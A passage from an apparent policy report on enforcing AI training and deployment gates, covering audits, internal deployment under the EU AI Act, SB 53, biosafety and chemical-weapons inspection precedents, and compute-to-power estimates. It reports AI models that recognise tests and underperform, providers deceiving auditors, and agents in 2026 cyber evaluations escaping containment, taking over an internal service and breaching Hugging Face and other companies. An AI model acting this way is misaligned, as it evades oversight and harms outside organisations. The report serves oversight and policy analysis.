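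A model's answers included no notice to users that it had changed. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, in documents that they could edit at any time. In both cases that Facchini could check, they gave less notice than they had promised. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of their hiring software for up to a year. Facchini proposes requiring a new audit whenever the model changes and labeling every answer with the exact version of the model that produced it. It is hard to decide which changes should require a new audit, because companies adjust their models often and a full evaluation each time would be expensive. An authority could use the statistical tests above to compare a model's answers frequently at low cost, and order a full evaluation only when the answers have clearly shifted.

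### Models that behave differently under test

An AI provider could cheat on tests much as Volkswagen did. Many identity tests use odd-looking prompts, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise them and send only those requests to the genuine model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) likewise describes providers that alter selected outputs to fool an auditor. The obvious defence is for auditors to send ordinary questions from ordinary accounts. *API-TAIL*'s prompts, for instance, include real conversations between people and chatbots. This is easy for an identity test but harder for an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, because its questions have to be about dangerous things.

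As CFG warned, a model might also recognise a test without anyone at the company intending it to. Undercover accounts help less in this case, because the model recognises the test from the question rather than from who sent it. Evaluators with access to the weights can also train the model on a task to see whether it has been underperforming, or examine its internal activity while it answers. Neither method is reliable enough to certify that a model is hiding nothing. A bad result is therefore much stronger evidence than a good one. If a model helps with a cyberattack during an evaluation, it is capable of doing so, but if it fails, the evaluators may not have found the right way to ask.

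### Published weights

An order to withdraw a model can't recover copies of published weights. An authority can make the company and the large download sites delete the file, which stops new downloads there, but anyone who already has a copy can keep using it and pass it on. If the developer later fixes a dangerous flaw, it can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Volkswagen's recall was slow, but the company could contact the cars' registered owners, whereas nobody keeps a register of who holds a copy of a model.

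Anyone with a copy can also train away the model's safeguards, cheaply in the cases that CFG cites. Lu and colleagues' experiments used a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B that no longer refused requests. If an authority later learns that a published model gives useful help with weapons, it can warn potential victims, but people who have copies can still use that capability.

An authority still has some influence over how widely people use the model. Gao and colleagues note that most users of Llama 3.1 405B have to go through a hosting company because the model is too large for their own hardware. Ordering hosting companies to stop offering a very large model would therefore cut off most of its ordinary users. It would do little to stop people from running a small model on a laptop, or to stop a criminal group or government with its own servers. A law could also require developers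 to offer a model through an API for a few months before publishing its weights. This would give outsiders time to find problems while the developer could still withdraw the model, although they would miss any that appear only after someone retrains it.

### What a product reveals about its training

A model's answers contain some clues about its origins. Gao and colleagues compared 13 models and found that answers were more alike within a family, such as Llama, than between models of similar size from different families. An auditor might use this to show that a model presented as new was adapted from someone else's. But the finding also suggests that answers are a poor guide to scale, which compute thresholds depend on. Test scores, which Erben and colleagues would use to find undeclared training runs, are too rough to show whether a developer used 9 × 10^24 or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

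Other training requirements leave no trace in a model's answers. A customer can't tell from a chatbot whether its developer notified the authority before training began or kept the weights secure during training. If the company never offers the model to the public, the public has no answers to examine.

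## Models used inside a company but never released

A deployment gate has no effect on internal deployment, the use of a model only inside the company that made it. Some models are used this way for a while before release, and others are never released. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, cites OpenAI's documentation to show that GPT-4 was available inside the company for six months before its public release.

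Pistillo, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, focuses mainly on companies that use such a model to develop its successors. Six months is long enough for two 90-day training runs, so a company could build two successors with the model's help before a deployment gate applied to the original model. If the company never released any of these models, the gate would never apply.

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

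In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when the models breached Hugging Face while looking for the answers to the test. Two models took part, according to OpenAI's technical report. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a version with more safeguards. The other, which "had the broadest confirmed role", was a research model that only a few employees used and that OpenAI never intended to release.

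OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. Around 26 May, one team noticed that an agent (a model carrying out a task on its own) had reached the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained control of an internal service. They took the service offline and resumed the cyber tests two days later.

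The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. It contained the attack, told law enforcement and published a disclosure on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. After another internal alert, the two companies compared their findings. OpenAI connected its models to the attack on 20 July and told the public a day later.

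According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a European Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard. OpenAI would have done so within about a day of finding the connection. But the intrusion had begun nine days before OpenAI found it, so even a duty to report immediately wouldn't have alerted the Commission much sooner.

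OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when the proper tools failed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A review before release would probably have missed this underlying fault too, and a company that doesn't plan to release a model has no reason to submit it for one.

### The other incidents of 2026

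Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It describes them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). UK government testers reported another case. Meta's Muse Spark model also broke into an outside system during an evaluation, according to an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

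Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. It is unclear who first noticed the intrusions by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models, or whether Meta and Google told any regulator before the press reported their cases.

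OpenAI handled some other incidents differently from the one at Hugging Face. Fischer and Presta report that one of its agents breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. The company took a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May. The Commission's AI Office knew about this case but had received no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

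Several jurisdictions already require developers to report some incidents. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public has heard of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, developers, government evaluators and the companies that agents breached. No US federal law clearly requires companies to report these incidents, and lawyers disagree about whether EU law covers them.

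### Whether the EU's AI Act covers an internal model

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". To prove a breach, the Commission would have to show that the Act covered the model and that the incident was serious enough.

The argument that unreleased models are not covered starts with the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's article combines this exclusion with two other definitions. A provider of a model is someone who places it on the market, and placing it on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. On this reading, a developer has no duties under Article 55 for a model it never sells.

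Article 2(8) adds a separate exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Küsters, of the think tank cep, concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the intrusion outside the reporting rules. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a test its developer thought was contained. OpenAI could argue that it ran a laboratory test, and the Commission could reply that the test took place partly on Hugging Face's servers.

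Apollo Research argues that the Act can cover internal deployment. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises Pistillo's memorandum, gives four possible grounds:

- The Act applies to providers that put AI systems into service, and the definition of this includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
- It applies to providers that place AI systems on the market, which could include making a system available for use in the developer's own business.
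- It applies to deployers located in the EU, which could include a developer's European staff.
- It applies when people in the EU use a system's output, for example if an American developer's internal model writes code for its office in Dublin.

All four grounds require some link to the EU. A company that kept both the model and its output inside its Californian offices might escape all of them, and an inspector would need the company's access logs to show that either had left.

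These grounds also concern AI systems, meaning a model together with the software that makes it usable, whereas Article 55 concerns models. The Act refers to putting systems into service but only to placing models on the market. Apollo Research responds by citing Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system. Most internal uses need such a system. The recital also supports the opposing view, because it exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. However, it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

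Even on Apollo Research's reading, the Act doesn't regulate the training of internal models, because Article 2(8) exempts everything before the first deployment of any kind, including pretraining and post-training. Pistillo separately points out that providers of models the Act does cover must manage systemic risk over the model's whole life, including development before release. A developer that trains a model for sale therefore has duties during training, but one that plans to keep the model for its own staff can argue that it has none until they start using it, and perhaps none after that.

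The remaining exemption, Article 2(6), covers models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Apollo Research thinks it is narrow, because the Act treats research aimed at products differently. Apollo borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which associates scientific research with controlled conditions and a laboratory scale. A model that simulates how a fruit fly walks would qualify. OpenAI's research model is harder to classify, because OpenAI trained it to be more persistent and to work better with other agents, and both abilities would be useful in a product.

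The developer's intentions matter a great deal, but outsiders mostly have to rely on what the developer says about them. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) referred to a "pre-release model". A week later, it updated the page to say the model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. The update may simply be more precise, but an investigator would need planning documents from before the incident to confirm that.

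The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol makes the Commission's case easier to argue. DIGITAL SME, a European association of small technology companies, points out that this model was a released product available in Europe, and that its provider was already required to secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission could not have used this argument if the research model had acted alone.

The Commission would still have to show that the incident was serious. The Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A theft of credentials and private code doesn't obviously fit. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance isn't binding.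 *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face incident, but that developers may not have to report future ones. OpenAI formally reported that incident but didn't report the one at RubyGems, so Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting the duty narrowly.

### The European Commission's response

When the Commission first discussed the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic in July, it couldn't yet compel answers. On 29 August, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had since sent its first formal requests for information. Huxiu reported that there were more than 30 recipients and that the Commission hasn't published the full list. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation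 and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and had sent both companies further requests by mid-October. According to Stanciuc, it wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any EU-based organisation. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On this theory, the Commission could pursue the companies for how they prepared and ran the tests, whether or not they had to report the results. By 6 December, the Commission had not opened either investigation.

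A company that thinks the Act doesn't cover its internal models can contest the requests or any later fine, and no court has yet ruled on whether it does. An order to withdraw a model from the EU market has little effect if the model was never on that market. OpenAI stopped training and running the research model on 25 July, before the Commission had any power to make it do so.

### What California requires

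California's SB 53 avoids much of this dispute because it expressly covers internal use. Large frontier developers must assess and manage catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use" of their frontier models, even if they never release them.

The public can't see whether companies comply. An earlier version of the bill would have made them publish their assessments of internal use. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, lawmakers removed this requirement, and developers instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Officials receive only what the developer chooses to summarise. If a summary left out a research model that a few employees were using, officials would have no public product or document to check it against.

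SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Lawmakers narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. They limited the duty to report hacking, for example, to cases of physical harm, according to the San Francisco Public Press. California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion didn't reach the threshold, according to GovAI. Laws in New York and Illinois will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours from the start of 2027, but Fischer and Presta consider those laws' definition of an incident essentially the same as California's, and no breakout so far has clearly met it.

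Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion if the governor hadn't vetoed it. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill but have since called for a stronger SB 53. For now, American authorities are relying on more general powers. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that 15 states have told the company to preserve its documents. A prosecution for hacking would be difficult. The federal computer crime law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, but OpenAI's staff had given the models a test and hadn't told them to attack Hugging Face.

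GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Under such a rule, the alert of 27 June might have been reportable. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, in the middle of the intrusion, whereas a 72-hour deadline, expiring on 30 June, would have given an authority 11 days to ask questions or have the tests stopped. But a deadline only helps if employees recognise the significance of an alert, and OpenAI's on-call staff had decided that this one wasn't a reason to stop the test.

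## Legal power to inspect private research: precedents from other fields

Governments already regulate some kinds of research before it leads to any product, and several of these laws apply to private laboratories that take no public money. Even where states have the power to inspect research, journalists and watchdog groups have found breaches that the inspection systems missed. In California, a town official found one after noticing a garden hose.

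### Embryo research in the United Kingdom

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 makes it a crime for anyone, including companies and self-funded scientists, to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, licenses each research project separately, for up to three years, and only if the work needs embryos. No licence can allow an embryo to grow beyond 14 days or after it develops a primitive streak (a line of cells that shows where the body's axis will be), whichever comes first.

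Inspectors can enter licensed premises at any reasonable time to examine the laboratory and its records, and they visit about every two years. They need a magistrate's warrant to search other premises. The maximum prison sentence is two years for unlicensed research and ten years for growing an embryo past the limit.

The system works much like requiring approval before an AI training run. Researchers need permission before they start, and a prohibited experiment is an offence whatever they do with the results. No breach of the 14-day limit has come to light, but for its first 25 years few laboratories could keep an embryo alive for much more than a week. In 2016 a Cambridge team grew embryos for 13 days and stopped because of the law. Nobody stood to make billions by breaking the limit, either, whereas an AI developer may think its future depends on the next training run.

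The Act's best-known failure came from its definition of an embryo as the product of fertilisation, because cloning produces an embryo without fertilisation. In November 2001 the High Court accepted a campaign group's argument that the Act didn't cover cloned embryos, and Parliament rushed through a ban on implanting them. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling two months later. Scientists have since learned to build embryo-like structures from stem cells, which the Act's drafters didn't anticipate either, and in 2024 British researchers adopted a voluntary code for them. A legal definition of a training run could go out of date in the same way.

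### The gene-edited twins in China

Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 banned the genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction but carried no criminal penalty. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited embryos to make them resistant to HIV, and twin girls were born from them in October 2018. The public found out on 25 November, when *MIT Technology Review* reported on an entry in a Chinese clinical trial register. He had submitted the entry only that month.

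The main safeguard was a hospital ethics committee, and official investigators concluded that He Jiankui had forged its approval. They also found that he had arranged for other people to take blood tests in place of the HIV-positive fathers, whom the rules barred from fertility treatment. Several American scientists knew of his plans, but none told the authorities.

The experiment was easy to prove once the story was out, because He Jiankui described it himself at a conference in Hong Kong. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime, but the children had already been born. A British-style licence would have given inspectors a reason to visit the clinic, but an edited embryo looks like any other under a microscope, so they would have tested for editing only if they already suspected it.

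### Dangerous pathogens in the United States

The United States closely regulates a small part of private biology. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a "select agent", one of a list of pathogens and toxins that includes anthrax and ricin, must register with the government first. This applies to companies as well as universities and government laboratories. The FBI checks the background of each person who wants access. Inspectors can arrive without notice and copy records. The government can suspend or revoke a registration or seek a fine, and possession without registration carries up to five years in prison.

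The Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together, reported that it had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024. Inspectors made 196 visits that year. The program suspended or revoked no registrations, although it notified the FBI of 14 possible crimes. These figures could reflect either good compliance or lenient enforcement. In 2025 the program took an average of 19 business days to issue a final inspection report, which would leave time to intervene in a three-month AI training run.

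Texas A&M University broke a reporting law even though its laboratories were subject to inspection. A worker caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in a university laboratory in 2006, and the university didn't report the infection. The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, uncovered the case the following year through a Texas public records request. The CDC then halted the university's select agent research, and the university paid a $1 million penalty.

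Inspectors are even less likely to find a problem at a facility they don't know about. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* cites a government notice listing at least 100 discoveries of select agents at unregistered facilities since 2003. In the Federal Register (2024), the government proposed making it mandatory to report such discoveries, but reporting would still depend on someone finding the agents.

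Suppose inspectors catch 80 percent of breaches at registered laboratories and 5 percent of those at unregistered sites. If half of all breaches happen at unregistered sites, inspectors catch 42.5 percent overall. Even perfect inspection of the registered laboratories would raise this only to 52.5 percent. An AI authority that audits declared training runs thoroughly would face the same limit unless it also looks for undeclared ones.

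### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, saw a hose sticking out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Workers let her in. According to *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, a report by the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, she found laboratory equipment, about 1,000 mice and vials with labels such as HIV. She alerted the county and the FBI. About two months later, the FBI told her it had closed its investigation because it believed the site held no weapons of mass destruction. Local officials searched the building under an inspection warrant on 16 March 2023.

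The U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California's *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator* describes an even earlier inspection, when the company was in Fresno. The company had sold faulty COVID tests, and one buyer sued and obtained a court-ordered inspection in mid-2022. It found pathogens in refrigerators, some of them in juice and soda containers. The owner, Jia Bei Zhu, moved the business to Reedley and renamed it.

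For much of what was in the warehouse, no one could prove a violation of federal pathogen rules. The CDC said it had no evidence of select agents there. The House committee found that private laboratories working with other pathogens faced no federal oversight of their research and could buy samples without the identity check required for cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine. A jury convicted Zhu of fraud and related offences in May 2026, but the city manager pointed out in ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) that none of the charges concerned the pathogens. The court had still not sentenced him in late October, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

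Officials disagree about how dangerous the laboratory was. Federal agencies determined that the pathogens were left over from a failed attempt to make COVID tests and posed no risk to humans. The House committee says nobody can know, because the CDC relied on the labels and refused to test the vials, many of which had no label or a coded one. The CDC told Newsweek that it "strongly disputes" the committee's criticism. Whoever is right, the case shows that a right of entry achieves little without rules about what is inside. Similarly, an inspector who found a large undeclared training run in a data centre could do little about it if no law required anyone to declare it.

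### Rules that depend on funding

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has had guidelines since 1976 for research with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. An institution that takes NIH money for such research must follow the guidelines in all its recombinant DNA work, including privately funded projects. A committee at the institution reviews the experiments, and the riskiest also need NIH's approval. NIH has no general right to enter a laboratory that takes none of its money, and its main sanction is to withdraw grants.

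In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. The *Los Angeles Times* broke the story, and NIH cut his funding. The sanction hurt Cline because he depended on grants, but it would have had little effect on a scientist with a wealthy private backer.

Local governments can make federal research guidelines compulsory, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, did in 1977 when it applied NIH's guidelines to every laboratory in the city, including those of private companies. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the ordinance evidently didn't drive the industry away.

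NIH proposed a replacement for the guidelines in August 2026. The draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover research with almost any biohazard at an institution that receives any NIH money, no matter who funds the project. NIH also asked the public how it might encourage other institutions to comply voluntarily, which implies that it can't require them to.

### American policy on privately funded research

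The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that some American biosafety rules cover only select agents and others cover only federally funded research. In May 2025, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) gave officials 180 days, until early November, to produce a strategy on dangerous research conducted without federal funding.

The following July, the U.S. government banned federal funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous in specified ways, such as helping them spread or resist treatment. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), institutions that receive federal life sciences money must check all their research and report privately funded work of this kind every year. A review body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work isn't covered.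 Violators can lose their funding immediately and for up to five years.

The policy only strongly encourages laboratories without federal money to comply, and warns that ignoring it may affect future funding. A footnote acknowledges that stopping the research everywhere would take new legislation. The question has gone to an interagency working group, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. CIDRAP also quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which objects that the ban is so broad it will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Purely computational work is mostly exempt, so training an AI model on biological data doesn't by itself fall under the ban.

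A policy of 5 November 2026 on synthetic DNA has the same limit. It requires federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) for dangerous sequences. These suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that a supplier that sells only to private customers can ignore the policy. The organisation wants Congress to merge two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier.

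Funding conditions would be an even weaker basis for a training gate. Frontier AI developers get their money from investors and customers, so the threat of losing research grants would have little effect on them. Government contracts might give officials more influence over the companies that want them, but a company could still decide that a training run was worth more than the contract.

### Treaties with and without inspectors

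The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires states to pass laws that bind their companies. A state must declare plants that make or use listed chemicals above set quantities, and international inspectors visit a selection of them. A laboratory may make up to 100 grams a year of even the most dangerous chemicals for medical or other research without declaring it, provided the work isn't for protection against chemical weapons.

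Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not. Inspectors can give as little as 12 hours' notice before arriving in the country, and the host cannot refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) uses this as a model for international warrants against secret AI projects, but notes that no country has ever requested such an inspection. Governments may hesitate because a search that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and invites a challenge in return.

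The procedure would also need changes before it could work for AI. The host gets 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, so it may have five days to prepare. It may also cover equipment and log off computer systems to protect secrets. These concessions are tolerable when inspectors are looking for a chemical, because traces remain on pipes and in soil. But inspectors looking for an undeclared training run would need access to the computers that the host is allowed to log off, and the host could easily delete the logs within five days.

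Syria is the Convention's clearest failure. It joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material, which international teams removed or destroyed. International investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. The members suspended Syria's voting rights only in 2021. Although inspectors had long doubted that the declaration was complete, nobody requested a challenge inspection.

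The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A member can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused or an ally may have a veto. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but ran a vast biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president acknowledged the military's role only in 1992. Negotiators tried to add inspections to the treaty, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors could tell weapons work from vaccine research and feared that inspections would expose companies' secrets.

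The treaty with inspectors has the better record, since its inspectors have verified the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, though they have been much less successful at finding what a member chose not to declare.

### Searches under the US Constitution

A law that let American officials enter a data centre would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. Inspectors normally need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry, but they don't need evidence against that owner. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down warrantless workplace safety inspections but accepted that a neutral plan for choosing sites would justify a warrant. An AI authority could plan to inspect every cluster above a certain size once a year and use that plan to ask a judge for warrants. The judge would not have to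 tell the company in advance.

The Court makes an exception to the warrant requirement for closely regulated industries, because their owners have reason to expect inspectors. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police entered a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, asked for its licence and records, and found stolen vehicle parts. The Court approved the search and set three conditions for laws that allow warrantless inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, the inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must tell owners what to expect and limit the inspectors' discretion.

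*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) narrowed the exception for closely regulated industries. Los Angeles had made it a crime for a hotel to refuse to show police its guest register. The Court held that a hotel must first have the chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. It said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards), and it declined to add hotels.

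It is uncertain whether frontier AI could become the fifth closely regulated industry. The government would argue that training a dangerous model threatens the public more directly than running a hotel does. Developers would reply that their industry has no history of close inspection, and that the limits on the exception would mean little if Congress could extend it to any industry by passing one law. Lawmakers could manage without the exception, because getting a warrant might take only a day or two of a three-month training run. The greater danger is that someone destroys records in the meantime. *Patel* allows police who suspect tampering to guard a hotel's register until their demand to inspect it is reviewed, and an AI law could similarly order a company to preserve its logs.

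Officials can also demand documents without entering the building. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency with the necessary authority can require records just to check that a company is obeying the law, as long as the demand is relevant and reasonably specific. Officials can observe a site from outside even more easily. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Court allowed the EPA to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant after the company refused a second inspection.

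### Code as speech, and trade secrets

An AI developer might also claim that a training gate violates its freedom of speech. American appeals courts have held that source code can count as speech, because programmers use it to communicate ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), one of those courts upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Under this approach, a restriction must serve a substantial interest unrelated to the ideas in the code and not burden much more speech than necessary.

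Requiring government permission before training is easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than banning the publication of weights or research, because running a computation on thousands of chips communicates nothing. A duty to secure the weights before training also doesn't depend on the content of the model's output. The government would have a harder time defending a refusal based on its dislike of the political opinions likely to appear in that output.

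The Constitution also limits when the government can compel speech, including through reporting requirements. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked California from making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A requirement to publish an opinion on whether a model might endanger humanity would be more open to challenge than a requirement to report the number of chips in a training run, which concerns plain facts.

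Trade secrets don't prevent inspection, but they affect what officials can do with the results. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the government's use and disclosure of data it had submitted to get its products approved. The Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can be property, and that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed data after explicitly promising confidentiality. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the law made clear that disclosure was possible. An AI law should therefore specify from the start who may see training records and what they may pass on. Leaks are the harder problem in practice, because compensation can't make a training method secret again once a rival knows it.

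### How far the comparison with AI holds

Pathogens and embryos are rare materials with few uses, so a regulator can regulate possession itself. Under the Select Agent Program, a company that keeps anthrax without registering breaks the law even if it never uses it. British researchers get most of their embryos from patients of licensed fertility clinics, and inspectors can compare the clinic's records with the laboratory's. Possession of 10,000 AI chips does not prove wrongdoing, because the chips have many lawful uses. A law requiring every owner to register would resemble the Select Agent Program but cover far more lawful activity.

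The sites where a frontier AI training run could happen are easier to find than the failures in biology suggest, because such a run needs a large data centre. He Jiankui needed only a small laboratory and a cooperative clinic, and the Reedley business fitted into a warehouse with about 30 refrigerators and freezers.

Pathogen rules are a better guide to small AI experiments. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. A ban on researching certain training methods would thus face the same problem as a ban on unregistered pathogens. The authority could inspect the laboratories it knew about but would need luck or informants to find the rest. Scher adds that many promising ideas fail at larger scale,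 so a secret group would still need a larger, more visible cluster to find out which ones work.

Chemical plants are the closest comparison for large training runs. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient in some inks but can also be turned into mustard gas. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, ink makers can still use it, but plants must declare their activity above a set quantity and are subject to inspection. A compute threshold with declarations and inspections would work the same way. Past training would be harder to detect, though, because inspectors can test a chemical sample for a substance that shouldn't be there, but a chip used to train a model last month can be answering customers' questions today, with no evidence of the earlier training unless someone kept the logs.

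## Finding data centres and tracking chips

To enforce a training gate, an authority needs a list of the sites with enough AI chips for a training run above the compute threshold. It can look for the buildings, which are large and use a lot of electricity, or track the chips from the factory. Either way, it first has to convert the threshold from FLOP into things that people can see or count.

### From FLOP to megawatts

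At about 40 percent of its peak speed, an Nvidia H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. The length of a training run is then:

days = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip × 86,400)

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 29 days for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53. Each H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. The cluster therefore needs about 140 megawatts (MW), which is what 115,000 American homes use on average.

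The same training run needs fewer chips if they are newer. An Nvidia Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilisation, it performs 10^15 useful FLOP per second and draws about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the power used by other equipment.

| Size of run | Chip | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | H100 | 10,000 | 14 MW |
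| 10^25 FLOP | Blackwell | 4,000 | 8 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | H100 | 100,000 | 140 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | Blackwell | 40,000 | 84 MW |

A site that uses 84 MW is easy to spot, but one that uses 8 MW, enough for a training run at the European threshold, looks like any other medium-sized data centre.

A rule about clusters also has to allow for time, because half as many chips can do the same training run in twice the time. Executive Order 14110's reporting limit for clusters, 10^20 operations per second, equals 40,000 Blackwell chips. A company with 20,000 would have had no cluster to report, although it could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. The limit would have to be about 3,200 chips to cover every site that could finish such a run within a year.

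### Satellite images, heat and electricity

Epoch AI maintains a public database of very large AI data centres, which it compiles from satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so Epoch's researchers count and measure the fans on a site's cooling equipment to work out how much heat it can remove. They use that figure to estimate the site's power and then its number of chips. Repeated images also show how fast construction is going, which could warn an authority months before a training run starts.

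When Epoch launched the database in November 2025, it covered 13 large American sites, which Epoch estimated held about 15 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. A government might find more, because Epoch chose to start with the biggest sites and can't demand records. But much of the remaining computing power is in places where Epoch's method works less well, such as smaller data centres, buildings that AI chips share with other equipment, and countries that publish few permits. The cooling equipment in the images may also arrive long before the chips.

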